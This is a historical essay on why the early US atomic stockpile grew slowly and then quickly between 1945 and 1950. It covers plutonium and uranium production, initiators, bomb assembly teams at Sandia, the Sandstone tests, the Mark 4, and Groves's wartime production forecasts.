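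### Plenty of uranium-235, but no good bomb for it

Oak Ridge had almost none of Hanford's technical problems. The gaseous diffusion plant K-25 and its extension K-27, which reached full operation in February 1946, ran better than their operators had expected. At the end of 1947 the AEC stopped making weapon-grade uranium in the electromagnetic plant, Y-12, because gaseous diffusion was cheaper and needed far fewer workers. The main danger was a strike, which workers at the diffusion plant threatened in December 1947. Williams worried that a walkout of even a few hours might do irreparable damage to the plant.

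The Department of Energy's *Highly Enriched Uranium*, a draft history of production from 1945 to 1996, gives annual figures. The table below includes only uranium enriched to at least 90 per cent. In 1945 and 1946 Oak Ridge fed less-enriched material from the diffusion plant into Y-12, so including that material would count some uranium twice. The last column divides each figure by 64 kilograms, the amount in the Hiroshima bomb.

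| Year | Uranium enriched to 90 per cent or more (kg) | Equivalent in gun bombs |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 and 1946 | 603 | 9 |
| 1947 | 1,746 | 27 |
| 1948 | 1,391 | 22 |

The fall in 1948 reflects the closure of Y-12, which had contributed 482 kilograms the year before. Production by gaseous diffusion rose.

The figure for 1945 and 1946 may be too low. Wellerstein's graph from the Army history shows that by the end of 1946 Y-12 had shipped Los Alamos uranium containing 1,041 kilograms of uranium-235. The Department of Energy credits Y-12 with only 695 kilograms of uranium-235 at all levels of enrichment over the same period. The reason for the difference is unclear. By the Army's figures, there was enough uranium for 17 gun bombs at the end of 1946, when the official stockpile was between nine and 13 bombs of all kinds.

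In March 1947 the inefficient gun bomb was still the only weapon that used uranium-235. Per kilogram, the plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb had released about 14 times as much energy as the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb. Wellerstein thinks that even if the war had continued, Los Alamos would probably have stopped making gun bombs and used its uranium in implosion bombs with composite cores, which contain both uranium and plutonium. The General Advisory Committee wanted a way to use uranium in implosion weapons as urgently as it wanted more plutonium.

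The shortage of fissile material was therefore partly a mismatch between the material and the available designs. Oak Ridge was making enriched uranium, which the United States could not yet use well, while Hanford struggled to make the plutonium that existing designs could use. Oak Ridge's output of weapon-grade uranium in 1947 was about 16 times the weight of plutonium that Hanford could make in a year at its early-1947 rate, yet none of the 50 cores in the mid-1948 count was for a gun bomb. A design that used both materials would have allowed a larger stockpile without any new reactors. It would not by itself have closed the gap between the plutonium on hand in 1947 and the 13 cores in the official count, however, and its absence does not fully explain that gap.

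## From bomb parts to a usable weapon

Besides a core, each bomb needed an initiator, an explosive sphere, firing equipment and a casing. A trained team then had to assemble the parts, charge the batteries, insert the core and load the five-ton bomb into one of the few B-29s that could carry it.

At best, the official totals for the 1940s count full sets of parts. The 13 bombs of 1947 were 13 cores with enough casings for all of them. The totals do not show whether every core had a working initiator, or whether anyone had assembled a bomb.

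The supply of non-nuclear parts alone was a poor guide to atomic strength. According to History News Network's *Was there a Third A-Bomb?*, the bomber base on Tinian, the Pacific island used for the attacks on Japan, had received enough of these parts for fifty bombs by late June 1945. Some were for practice drops. By then, Hanford had separated enough plutonium for about two cores.

### The briefing of 3 April 1947

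On 3 April 1947, AEC chairman David Lilienthal took his fellow commissioners to the White House to tell President Truman what they had found in their first three months. Hewlett and Duncan describe the meeting in detail.

At Lilienthal's suggestion, Truman read the commissioners' short report himself. It began with the very small supply of atomic bombs. The next sentence started "The actual number for which all necessary parts are available is" and ended in a blank, because the commissioners would give the figure only aloud. When Truman reached the blank, Lilienthal told him the number.

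Truman was visibly shocked. He read on: "None of these bombs is assembled." The civilian teams that had always done this highly technical work no longer existed, and the military had not finished training their replacements. Nobody spoke as Truman read and the commissioners followed in their own copies. The remaining pages covered the need for weapon tests and for a bomb that made better use of uranium-235. They also covered the dangerously low stocks of certain parts, the state of the Hanford reactors, the wasteful separation process and the shortage of ore.

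When Truman looked up, Lilienthal thought he seemed grim and grey. Lilienthal had just begun to explain what the Commission proposed to do when Charles Ross, a White House secretary, came in to say that the Senate had voted down a motion to send the commissioners' nominations back to committee. The vote followed weeks of bitter debate about whether Lilienthal was fit for the job. Lilienthal lost track of what he was saying, and the meeting ended without any decisions.

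They met again on 16 April. Truman had locked the earlier document in his personal safe. He now approved a memorandum on the year's production, which again had blanks in place of the numbers. Lilienthal supplied the numbers aloud, and Truman asked him to write them in and keep the paper at the AEC because it was too sensitive even for the White House files.

Truman may have known more beforehand than this account suggests. According to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Defense’s Nuclear Agency, 1947–1997* (2002), an official history of the military's nuclear organisation, General Eisenhower had told Truman in September 1946 how few bombs there were. Truman then cancelled the third of the planned Bikini tests. About six bombs remained, by the agency's count, and Truman thought that was enough to win a war. If he already knew this, the news that no bomb was assembled might have alarmed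 him more than the number. Yet Hewlett and Duncan write that he was shocked when Lilienthal told him the number, before he had read about assembly. Perhaps he had expected the stockpile to grow over the winter.

### Seven bombs, nine or thirteen

Hewlett and Duncan could not print the number that Lilienthal gave. The usual figure comes from David Alan Rosenberg's 1982 article on the early stockpile, which put it at probably seven. Set beside the component counts, it shows how much the answer depends on what one counts:

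| What existed in 1947 | Number | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of non-nuclear parts | 29 | 30 June |
| Cores | 13 | 30 June |
| Bombs with all necessary parts | probably 7 | 3 April |
| Assembled bombs | 0 | 3 April |

Seven is lower than the official totals of nine for mid-1946 and 13 for mid-1947. There are two plausible explanations. The nine may have included the two bombs exploded at Bikini in July 1946, which would leave seven if the programme had added none since. The dating by Norris and colleagues counts against this, however. Alternatively, there may still have been nine cores in April, but two lacked something essential.

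The stockpile hardly grew between the summer of 1946 and the spring of 1947. Norris and colleagues write that the first production-model Fat Man did not enter it until April 1947. On April 25, technicians first succeeded in assembling newly made explosive castings. The official table adds four bombs for the fiscal year ending in June 1947, so all four probably arrived in its last three months.

### Explosive castings and initiators

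General James McCormack, the AEC's director of military application, was at Los Alamos on the day of the first White House meeting and went to the Sandia base the next day. On 12 April he told Carroll Wilson, the AEC's general manager, that the most critical items were high-explosive castings and initiators.

The castings were the precisely shaped blocks of explosive that surrounded the core. The Navy made them at Inyokern in the California desert, in buildings not designed for production, and failed for months before it made acceptable ones. Groves had approved more buildings in October 1946, but six months later construction had not begun. McCormack did not expect extra output before April 1948, and had his staff look at old ordnance plants, including one at Burlington, Iowa.

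Castings seem to have stopped limiting the number of usable bombs quite soon. By the end of June 1947 there were 16 more sets of non-nuclear parts than cores. If each of those sets included its explosive, the shortage had shifted from castings to nuclear parts within three months of McCormack's warning.

The initiator was a walnut-sized ball of polonium and beryllium at the centre of the core. When the explosion crushed it, radiation from the polonium struck the beryllium and knocked out neutrons. Polonium has a half-life of about 138 days, so 84 per cent of it decays in a year. An initiator made on 1 August 1945 would have had less than 5 per cent of its polonium left by the White House briefing.

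The programme therefore had to keep making initiators just to keep the stockpile at its existing size. If technicians replaced each initiator after a single half-life, a stockpile of 13 bombs would need about 34 new ones a year, and a stockpile of 50 would need about 132. The real schedule may have been different, but demand would still have risen in proportion to the number of bombs. Plutonium cores, by contrast, accumulated from year to year.

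Monsanto's temporary works at Dayton had been adequate for the few initiators the country needed during the war but could not supply a growing stockpile, so the AEC was building a new plant for Monsanto at Miamisburg, Ohio. Walter Williams, the director of production, gave it the highest priority, and in late March 1947 the commissioners approved double shifts for the builders. The whole plant was to be underground. McCormack questioned the need for such an elaborate design, which was delaying the purchase of materials, but thought it was too late to change it. Williams spent part of April pressing suppliers for steel.

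Meanwhile, Dayton added a shift, and Los Alamos delayed research to make more initiators itself. Wilson also wanted a second plant on another site for strategic reasons. A single attack or accident could otherwise have stopped the supply.

### Putting together a Mark 3

The Mark 3 had hundreds of parts, some of them heavy, dangerous or toxic. According to Abrahamson, a historian and retired Army officer, the initiator sat inside two plutonium hemispheres, which sat inside a shell of natural uranium. Two layers of explosive, made up of 64 blocks, surrounded the uranium, and a thin metal shell enclosed them. One cone bolted to the sphere held the batteries and capacitors that fired the detonators. A second held the clocks, barometers and radar sets that controlled when the bomb fired. An armoured casing covered everything.

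Much of this equipment was originally made for other purposes. The radars had warned fighter pilots of aircraft approaching from behind, and crews had to adjust them to measure height above the ground. They then took each set up in a small plane, climbing and diving to check that it triggered at the right altitude. The outer explosive blocks had to go off at the same instant, and crews checked this with a special high-speed camera.

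Assembly time depended on the starting point. According to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a group of scientists might need 30 days to assemble a complete bomb from its components. A specially trained team of 39 took more than two days, partly because the adhesive that held the explosive blocks in place dried slowly. Richard Bice, an engineer at Sandia, recalled that it took a team of experts a week. At two days per bomb, one trained team would have needed two weeks to assemble the seven bombs of April 1947, but no such team existed then.

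The bomb-makers could not avoid this delay by assembling bombs in peacetime and storing them. The batteries took 24 hours to charge and needed recharging after three days, which meant taking off the casing. After one recharge, they had to be replaced. The core limited how long a bomb could stay ready even more, because plutonium gives off heat as it decays. Within a few hours of insertion, it could warm the surrounding uranium enough to soften the inner explosive blocks. The designers therefore left a trap door in the metal shell so that the crew could insert the core shortly before loading. The crew lifted out two explosive blocks with a suction device and slid the core in. If the flight was delayed, they had to take the core out again and let the explosive cool.

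A bomb could stay fully ready for only a few hours, and nearly ready for only a few days. Technicians had to open the core periodically to check the initiator, even while it was in storage. An order to attack would have required days of skilled work on each bomb.

### The scientists leave Los Alamos

The teams that knew how to do this work began to break up as soon as the war ended. Most of the well-known scientists left Los Alamos in 1945. Universities were offering even junior physicists exceptional posts, and Congress did not settle who would run the laboratory until August 1946. Groves went to Los Alamos in August 1945 to persuade people to stay. One engineer recalled that Groves talked mainly about himself and that the speech made people leave faster.

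Norris Bradbury, a physicist and naval officer, took over from Oppenheimer as the laboratory's director. In August 1946 he wrote to Groves that the country's most serious atomic weakness was the lack of an organization that could assemble a bomb at short notice. He thought that in an emergency the laboratory could produce the parts faster than anyone could gather and train a crew to assemble them. If he was right, more castings or initiators would not have given the country a usable weapon much sooner.

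Many of the remaining assembly experts went to the Pacific for the Bikini tests and left the programme when the operation ended. According to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the United States could not assemble a bomb for the next six to eight months. Colonel Gilbert Dorland, who was in charge of the stockpile at Sandia, later said, "We were plain bluffing."

Much of the knowledge left with the scientists. They had built the wartime bombs largely by trial and error, and left behind thousands of reports but no production lines or operating manuals. Bradbury's staff did not know whether explosive blocks made at Inyokern would behave like those made at Los Alamos, or whether blocks from 1945 would still work in 1947. They could not even be sure that the wartime blocks had been reliable, since the original designers might have been lucky.

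In February 1947 some members of the General Advisory Committee considered the leadership at Los Alamos inexperienced and uninspired. The committee debated moving the laboratory but decided to rebuild it where it was. In April Oppenheimer brought several members there to settle the technical questions that had held up work for more than a year. The visit had a considerable effect on the scientists, and by the summer fewer people were leaving. Bradbury was also giving younger scientists a chance to lead.

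Living conditions improved more slowly. When the AEC's new manager, Carroll Tyler, arrived in July, most of the town's 7,000 people still lived in temporary wartime buildings. The town had few paved streets and almost no private telephones. The laboratory still had to purify plutonium and make bomb parts, so the people who might have designed better weapons spent much of 1947 keeping the old one in production.

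### Soldiers take over at Sandia

Groves had already decided that soldiers should assemble the bombs. In the summer of 1946 he sent Dorland to Sandia, an airfield outside Albuquerque where the government was cutting up surplus warplanes for scrap. The Los Alamos laboratory had moved its Z Division there to engineer and assemble weapons. Dorland formed a special engineer battalion from some of the Army's best young officers, none of whom had studied atomic energy. Forty officers and 60 enlisted men were to form three assembly teams.

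The trainees had to teach themselves much of the work from Los Alamos manuals, because the scientists doubted that soldiers could master it and at first gave them little help. Early on, the trainees found several explosive blocks stuck together and tried to dissolve the glue with alcohol and petrol. An expert from Los Alamos saw this and immediately evacuated the building, because petrol and the explosive form a mixture that a slight knock can set off.

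Dorland also changed how the bombs were assembled. The scientists had built each bomb one step at a time, with every member of the team working on every stage. Dorland split the work among three groups, one for the core, one for the electrical equipment, and one for the explosive sphere and casing. The groups could work at the same time, and each person had less to learn. They tested parts in storage and assembled some sections in advance. Abrahamson reports that these changes cut assembly from days to hours.

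The date when the soldiers became competent is harder to establish. Groves told the AEC on 30 April 1947 that the battalion had been ready to assemble explosive charges since 15 December 1946. Abrahamson likewise writes that it had assembled a Fat Man and loaded it onto a B-29 by the end of 1946. But the commissioners had just told Truman that the training was incomplete, and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency writes that by June 1947 the battalion had still not held a proper trial assembly or an exercise with the air force. Groves had a motive to sound optimistic, because he wanted the military to have custody of the bombs. Most likely, the soldiers could assemble a bomb in their own workshop by early 1947, but nobody had shown that they could do it under wartime conditions.

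Crews also had to be able to assemble bombs at overseas bases with no suitable buildings, because a B-29 could not fly from the United States to Soviet targets and back. Army engineers designed a portable building, 20 feet by 100, that kept out static electricity and held a steady temperature.

In the first full test, between 15 and 25 November 1947, Dorland's team took parts for six bombs out of storage and partly assembled them. The team then flew them and the portable building to Wendover Field in Utah, by a long route that imitated an overseas flight. There it finished the bombs and handed them to the bomber group that had attacked Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The group flew practice missions with the bombs and dropped one, without a fissile core, at Inyokern. A puff of white smoke showed that the explosive had gone off at the right height.

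The exercise also showed that many stored components needed lengthy repairs before use, so some sets that were complete on paper were not ready for assembly. Dorland lent officers to Z Division to inspect parts when they arrived from the manufacturers and when they returned from exercises.

Sandia's buildings were still mostly wooden, and Z Division struggled to hire people because of poor housing and long waits for security clearance. But in 1948 the division's staff grew from 320 to 700 in seven months, and in August the AEC approved the purchase of land for permanent buildings that it expected to cost $15 million. Mervin Kelly of Bell Telephone Laboratories inspected Sandia for the AEC and reported in May 1949 that it had improved greatly since 1947 but that much of the work was amateurish. That July the AEC announced that it was negotiating with Western Electric, the manufacturing arm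 of the Bell telephone system, to run Sandia.

### Enough crews for the stockpile

By January 1949 Dorland's unit had seven fully qualified assembly teams, according to Abrahamson, and was preparing fourteen more by the middle of 1950. Whether seven were enough depends on how quickly the bombs had to be ready. In November 1947 one team had prepared six bombs in about ten days, including the journey. At that pace, one team could have prepared the 13 bombs of mid-1947 in about three weeks, so a shortage of crews no longer made a stockpile of that size unusable.

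But the stockpile was growing too. If it increased steadily between the official counts, it held about 110 bombs at the start of 1949, or about 16 for each of the seven teams. At the 1947 pace, the teams could have prepared them all in just under four weeks. With 21 teams and 299 bombs in mid-1950, each team would have had about 14 bombs to prepare, slightly fewer than in 1949. These estimates assume that every team had a suitable base, working parts and fresh initiators. The work may also have gone faster than estimated, since the crews had more practice by 1949 and the factory-made Mark 4 was beginning to replace the bomb they had learned to build by hand.

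## Why the stockpile grew quickly from 1948 to 1950

The United States added four bombs to its stockpile in fiscal 1947 and 264 in fiscal 1950, although about half of the 264 only replaced retired weapons. Hanford could already supply enough plutonium for the growth in fiscal 1948. Growth in the next two years relied on cores that needed less plutonium and on a recovery at Hanford's old reactors. Factory production also made bombs easier to build, though its effect is the hardest to measure. The plants the government ordered in 1949 and 1950 came too late to add to the stockpile of 299.

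### Catching up with the plutonium supply

At the end of April 1947, the United States had enough unused plutonium for about 45 cores of the Nagasaki type, but two months later it had only 13 cores. If Hanford had kept producing nine kilograms a month, there would have been enough plutonium for about 65 cores by the end of June 1948, when the official count was 50. The stockpile could therefore almost quadruple in that year without better cores or any increase in plutonium production.

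Much of the change happened at Los Alamos. Hewlett and Duncan report that in the spring of 1947, the division responsible for the nuclear parts was still finalizing the specifications for the standard core and writing manuals that technicians could follow. That summer it turned to making more parts. The supply of non-nuclear parts also nearly doubled over the fiscal year.

Ore deliveries fell short of expectations, but this had little effect on the number of bombs. The AEC had expected 3,125 tons of uranium oxide in the year to April 1948 but received only 2,011 tons in the year to June, according to procurement figures in Hewlett and Duncan. Deliveries rose to 2,241 tons the next year and 3,063 the year after, while the number of bombs grew much faster.

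By the end of 1947 Los Alamos also had a way to use Oak Ridge's plentiful enriched uranium. According to Norris and colleagues, the stockpile by then included composite cores for the Mark 3, made with both plutonium and enriched uranium. It is unclear how many of the 50 cores in the mid-1948 stockpile were composite. In early 1948 the AEC expected Hanford to remain the main source of bomb material unless Los Alamos found a better way to use uranium-235, so composite cores had probably made little difference yet.

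### Operation Sandstone

On 27 June 1947, Truman approved Operation Sandstone, a series of tests of new weapon designs. The military had held the Bikini tests the year before to see what atomic bombs did to ships. Los Alamos ran the technical side of Sandstone, and the armed forces provided a task force of almost 10,000 men. They chose Eniwetok, an atoll in the Marshall Islands, and planned to relocate its 140 inhabitants.

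The shortage of weapons nearly stopped the Sandstone tests, which were meant to relieve it. On 31 March 1948 the Soviet authorities ordered inspections of military trains to Berlin. The next day, American officials discussed postponing Sandstone to save their few weapons and bring the assembly teams home. General Kenneth Nichols, Groves's successor as head of the military's atomic weapons organisation, wanted to go ahead with the first shot but thought they might have to cancel the other two.

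In the end the task force fired all three, each from a tower:

| Shot | Local date, 1948 | Yield (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray | 15 April | 37 |
| Yoke | 1 May | 49 |
| Zebra | 15 May | 18 |

Pilotless aircraft flew through the first cloud to collect radioactive particles, which chemists can use to work out how much of a bomb's fissile material has split. Some of the most informative substances decayed quickly, so relays of planes got the samples to Los Alamos in less than 30 hours.

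Sandstone tested composite cores and levitated cores. In a levitated core, a gap separates the fissile material from the heavy shell around it. The explosive drives the shell across the gap, so the shell gains speed before it strikes the core, as a hammer does when it is swung at a nail rather than pressed against it. According to Norris and colleagues, levitation increased the yield from the same quantity of fissile material by 75 per cent. The three yields alone are not enough to confirm that figure, because they also depend on how much plutonium and uranium each device contained.

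If yield were proportional to the amount of fissile material, a levitated core could match the old yield with 57 per cent of the material, so the same supply would make 75 per cent more bombs. The actual increase was probably lower, because a smaller core loses more of its neutrons and splits a smaller share of its nuclei.

The programme also used some of the benefit to make bombs more powerful. The average yield in the stockpile was about 25 kilotons in mid-1949. If the older weapons still in the stockpile a year later averaged the same yield, the 264 new ones averaged about 33 kilotons.

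Los Alamos acted on the Sandstone results in May 1948, before the third and final shot. Its director, Norris Bradbury, gave first priority to parts for the new Mark 4 bomb, even if that meant leaving bombs of the old type unfinished. The laboratory immediately stopped making standard cores and kept all its fissile material for the new models. Later that month, Bradbury told visiting officials that Sandstone had made almost every component of the existing bombs obsolete.

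### From the Mark 3 to the Mark 4

The Mark 3 was a poor weapon to make in quantity. Norris and colleagues describe it as too large and heavy, with an awkward shape, a weak tail and an overcomplicated firing system. In late 1947 Bradbury still considered the stockpiled bombs closer to laboratory devices than production models, and thought testing and assembling them required scientists more than technicians with checklists.

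Los Alamos and its engineering branch at Sandia had been working on the Mark 4 since before Sandstone. Engineers built full mock-ups to settle the size and position of every small part. The new design relaxed some of the most troublesome specifications, which made the factories' work easier. The Mark 4 became the first mass-produced atomic bomb, and production ran from March 1949 to April 1951.

Only the last four months of fiscal 1949 fell within that period, so the Mark 4 cannot account for most of the 123 weapons added to the stockpile that year. The next year's retirements support this. The 135 weapons retired in fiscal 1950 were almost certainly Mark 3s, because the country would have had little reason to withdraw new Mark 4s. If so, at most 35 of the 170 weapons in the stockpile in mid-1949 were Mark 4s, and at least 88 of the 123 added that year were Mark 3s. Many of these probably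 had composite cores, since Los Alamos had stopped making the old standard core the year before.

By the same reasoning, the factories made no more than about nine Mark 4s a month at first. In fiscal 1950 the country added an average of 22 weapons a month, presumably nearly all Mark 4s. This increase is the clearest sign that easier manufacture made a difference, although the factories also needed enough cores for the casings.

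Retiring so many old bombs helped the total rise, because the programme could reuse their plutonium. If a new core needed four kilograms of plutonium instead of the 6.2 in the Nagasaki bomb, two old cores would supply enough for three new ones. The benefit was smaller for any retired Mark 3 that already had a composite core. Replacing the old bombs also spared crews from maintaining two very different weapons.

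### The recovery at Hanford

In early 1947 Hanford was running only two of its three reactors, at reduced power, because radiation was making their graphite swell. Fast neutrons knocked carbon atoms out of position, and the displaced atoms pushed the material apart. That year General Electric's researchers found that many of these atoms moved back into place at higher temperatures.

Heating the graphite could slow its swelling. Operators could do this by mixing carbon dioxide into the surrounding helium, because carbon dioxide carries heat away less well. Running a reactor at higher power also heated the graphite, and it produced more plutonium. Better water treatment reduced corrosion, and improved fuel slugs could stay in the reactor longer without blistering.

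In March 1948 the AEC's general manager, Carroll Wilson, concluded that the two working reactors were unlikely to fail suddenly and would last at least three more years, so there was no longer a strong reason to keep the B reactor in reserve. The AEC authorised its restart in April, and all three reactors were running by that summer. By March 1950 the AEC's reactor safety committee had approved running them at 305 megawatts each, up from the original design power of 250. Three reactors at 305 megawatts have more than 80 per cent more power than two at 250, and plutonium output rises roughly in line with power.

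Two new reactors, H and DR, had much less effect on the stockpile before mid-1950. More than 10,000 construction workers were at Hanford by March 1948, but H did not start until October 1949. If H followed the wartime timetable of nearly five months from first slug to first delivery, its plutonium would have arrived around March 1950, less than four months before the count of 299. General Electric also began using H that year to make tritium, a form of hydrogen for the planned thermonuclear tests, which reduced the reactor's plutonium output.

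DR was nearly complete by March 1949 but had no water supply of its own. The AEC had intended it to replace the D reactor and take over D's pumps, but D had recovered and still needed the pumps. The two reactors together needed about 64,000 gallons a minute, and D's waterworks could supply about 40,000. DR did not start until October 1950.

Redox, the process for recovering uranium from irradiated slugs, contributed nothing in these years. In early 1949 the AEC was still waiting for DuPont engineers to review the project and help it choose between two types of equipment.

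### How much the new cores added

The plutonium supply gives a rough measure of how much difference the new cores made. Hanford had separated 302 kilograms by the end of April 1947, and at the end of 1950 it was producing about 42 kilograms a month, three times the 1946 rate. The production rate between those dates is uncertain, so the table below uses two estimates.

The lower estimate is based on plutonium production of nine kilograms a month until June 1948, then rising steadily to 42 by December 1950. The upper estimate uses the average 1946 rate until June 1948 and 42 kilograms a month after that. It is deliberately too high, because only three reactors were running for most of the period. Both estimates use 6.2 kilograms per core and subtract the four plutonium bombs exploded in 1945 and 1946.

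| 30 June | Official count | Old-type cores possible, lower estimate | Old-type cores possible, upper estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 50 | 65 | 76 |
| 1949 | 170 | 95 | 157 |
| 1950 | 299 | 151 | 238 |

In 1948 the United States had enough plutonium to make all its weapons with the old type of core. By mid-1949, even the upper estimate of its plutonium was too small to supply 170 weapons with such cores, and by mid-1950 the shortfall was between 61 and 148 cores. Designs that used less plutonium therefore made possible between about a fifth and a half of the mid-1950 stockpile. The average weapon can have held only about three to five kilograms of plutonium.

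These figures probably underestimate the effect of the new designs, because the calculation ignores the plutonium in the Sandstone devices and any material tied up in processing or research. They also do not separate the effect of composite cores from that of levitation, and the Mark 4 used both. A composite core saves plutonium by using uranium in its place, while levitation gets more energy out of both materials.

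Even with the new designs, Hanford's recovery was essential. If Hanford had produced nine kilograms a month throughout, it would have made a little over 640 kilograms by mid-1950, enough for about 100 old-type cores after the same subtraction. Los Alamos would have had to cut the average plutonium per weapon to about two kilograms to make 299 weapons from that supply.

### The expansion decisions of 1949 and 1950

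In April 1948 Truman approved a production plan that kept output of fissile material at about the level authorised for 1947. In practice, this let the AEC make as much as its existing plants could produce until the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, set higher requirements. By January 1949 stocks of fissile material were well ahead of schedule. The AEC was preparing to tell the President that, with the Sandstone designs, it could make more bombs than the Joint Chiefs had requested in late 1947. The military replied that it now wanted substantially more.

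The first big addition was K-29, an extension to the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, which the commissioners approved on 9 March 1949. It would extract more uranium-235 from each ton of ore at a lower cost per kilogram. Walter Williams, the director of production, expected it to be working by the middle of 1951.

On 26 May the military asked for still more. Wilson calculated that four reactors could meet the targets Truman had approved in April. The new request would require waterworks for DR and another diffusion plant, at a cost of at least $230 million. In July Truman ordered a review by the secretaries of state and defence and the AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal. After the Soviet test in August, Lilienthal told Hanford to go ahead with the DR waterworks at once.

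In January 1950 Truman decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb. On 8 June, before the Korean War began, he approved two reactors, mainly to make tritium, at a new site that became Savannah River in South Carolina. The government added three more reactors there after the war broke out.

| Project | Approved | Running |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of B reactor | April 1948 | Summer 1948 |
| H reactor | Late 1947 | October 1949 |
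| DR reactor | Late 1947; waterworks, autumn 1949 | October 1950 |
| K-29 uranium plant | March 1949 | Planned for mid-1951 |
| First Savannah River reactor | June 1950 | December 1953 |

Restarting an existing reactor took a few months, but building new plants took years. According to Hewlett and Duncan, the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) plant construction cost $256 million in both fiscal 1949 and 1950, then rose to $459 million in 1951 and $1,082 million in 1952. The AEC reported that during 1950 it ran all its existing plants at full capacity while completing plans for new ones.

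The stockpile grew by 139 weapons in fiscal 1951, only slightly more than in each of the previous two years. It then grew by 403 in fiscal 1952, to 841, and by 328 in fiscal 1953, to 1,169. The fiscal 1952 increase came more than two years after the approval of K-29 and the order for the DR waterworks, about when their output could have reached the bomb factories.

The new plants may not explain all of that jump. In fiscal 1951 the stockpile's total explosive power nearly quadrupled while the number of weapons rose by less than half, so some of the extra material probably went into bigger bombs. New models also arrived, including the lightweight Mark 5 in May 1952. Savannah River had supplied no plutonium even by mid-1953, when the stockpile held 1,169 weapons, because its first reactor started up about six months later.

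## Whether the slow start was forced or chosen

The AEC restarted Hanford's B reactor within a few months in 1948, after two years idle. The lesson of the early stockpile depends on how much of the rest of the delay was avoidable. If nine bombs in mid-1946 and 13 in mid-1947 were the most the United States could make, then even a country with a proven design and working factories needs years to build an arsenal. If it could have made many more but chose to demobilise, the figures are a poor guide to how fast a determined government could have built one.

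### The forecast of July 1945

The best evidence that the slow start was chosen dates from the last weeks of the war. In *Bomb Production Schedule, July 30, 1945*, Groves (1945) told General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, to expect three or four bombs in September, "either four or three" in October, at least five in November and seven in December. He expected output to rise markedly in early 1946. The wording suggests a total of seven bombs for September and October, which makes 19 by the end of the year.

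If the programme had held the December rate through 1946, without the further rise Groves expected, it would have made another 84 bombs, for a total of 103. The official count for mid-1946 is nine, and the stockpile hardly grew before the following spring.

Groves had reason to trust the schedule. According to History News Network, Oppenheimer had sent him a similar one in January, with one bomb of each type on 1 August, two or three more plutonium bombs in September and three in October. On 24 July, Groves (1945) wrote in *Plan of Operations* that he expected the gun bomb to be ready between 1 and 10 August and the first plutonium bomb by about 6 August. Crews dropped the gun bomb on 6 August and the plutonium bomb on 9 August.

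Hanford's later output also fits the forecast fairly well, although the country did not turn it into bombs. By the end of 1945 Hanford had separated about 102 kilograms of plutonium, which left enough for 14 cores of the Nagasaki type after Trinity and Nagasaki. The forecast already included a uranium bomb in September and another in October, so uranium would have had to supply only a few more to reach 19. Some of the December plutonium would have arrived too late to use, but the total was achievable.

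### The third bomb

Production was ahead of schedule when the war ended. On 10 August Groves (1945) wrote to Marshall that manufacture of the next plutonium bomb, planned for use after 24 August, was four days ahead. Los Alamos could ship the last components on 12 or 13 August, and the bomb would be ready to drop in the first suitable weather after 17 or 18 August.

Marshall wrote on Groves's memorandum about the third atomic bomb that nobody was to release the bomb over Japan without the President's express authority. *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)*, from The President and the Bomb, explains that until then the strike order of 25 July had let bomber crews use further bombs as soon as they were ready. Truman told the cabinet on 10 August that the atomic bombing would stop.

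Groves also suggested delaying the shipment to give Japan time to surrender, and Marshall agreed to wait until noon on 13 August. According to the George C. Marshall Foundation's *Gen. Marshall and Gen. Groves, August 1945* (2023), the deadline passed with no word from Tokyo. Groves could reach neither Marshall nor the Secretary of War, so he exceeded his instructions and kept the fissile material in the United States. The core never left Los Alamos, though Tinian already had plenty of the other parts.

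The programme could have had more bombs in August 1945 if it had used its uranium differently. The uranium in the Hiroshima bomb would have made several implosion cores, according to a reply to a reader under *The Hiroshima Phone Call (1945)*, a blog post about the day of the attack. But nobody had tested such a core, and the gun bomb was ready.

### What the forecast depended on

The December figure depended on a design that Los Alamos had not proved. In the July plan, Groves wrote that the increase to seven bombs a month was "dependent upon" a switch to composite cores. He called the change thoroughly sound and expected no difficulty in production.

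Six days later Groves was more cautious. He told Marshall that he had not adopted the composite core because new designs always carried a risk of trouble. If the programme switched after 1 August, it would lose ten days of production and take about a month to make them up. He preferred to wait until he knew the effects of the existing bomb. The forecast of seven in December stayed in the memorandum. He may have expected to make the change in the autumn, or to fill the gap with implosion bombs that used only uranium. He thought the first of these would be about two-thirds as effective as the plutonium bomb, and that the design would match it by November.

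Plutonium alone could not have supported seven bombs a month. Hanford produced about 21 kilograms in its best month, November 1945, enough for three or four Nagasaki-type cores. Seven bombs could have contained only three kilograms each on average. Even in 1950, when Los Alamos had the results of the Sandstone tests, the average weapon probably held between three and five kilograms.

Running the reactors faster also risked weaker bombs. Groves warned that the plutonium would contain more of the isotope that had ruled out a gun-type plutonium bomb. Some bombs might therefore go off too early and release less energy, though he still expected them to yield the equivalent of thousands of tons of TNT.

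High power was also making the reactors' graphite swell. Plutonium output had already fallen by February 1946, before the Army shut down the B reactor, so the rise Groves had predicted for early 1946 did not occur. It is unclear how much of this early fall came from damage and how much from peacetime caution. With the war over, the government had little reason to risk losing the reactors, though it might have accepted that risk in wartime.

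Groves was forecasting bombs for immediate use. A stockpile is harder to maintain because initiators decay and must be replaced. If technicians replaced each one after one half-life, 103 stored bombs would have needed about 23 new initiators a month, on top of the seven for new bombs. The temporary works at Dayton probably could not have made that many, so having a hundred bombs in storage at the end of 1946 would have been harder than dropping a hundred by then.

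### Demobilisation at Los Alamos

Technical work at Los Alamos almost stopped in the months after the surrender, according to the Manhattan District's history of the laboratory. The staff disagreed about the laboratory's future. One group, led by a very senior scientist, wanted to abandon it and leave it as a monument. Others wanted it to do only peaceful research, and a third group thought it had to keep designing and making bombs.

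Bradbury had agreed in October 1945 to serve as director for only six months, or until Congress passed a law on atomic energy. He sided with the third group but planned for a staff about a third of its wartime size. About 1,600 enlisted men, many of them technically trained, were waiting for discharge, and the laboratory had no houses for the civilians who would replace them. In September the laboratory had started university-style courses to help younger staff return to their studies. Nearly 700 people enrolled, and the classes met during working hours.

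Bomb production suffered almost at once. By the autumn of 1945, Los Alamos could cast full-sized explosive blocks on a production line, but it made its last full-scale charge that October because it was losing workers and the buildings were no longer safe. A water shortage then stopped all explosives production on 19 December. The Navy's plant at Inyokern did not deliver reasonably satisfactory castings until the winter of 1946, about a year later.

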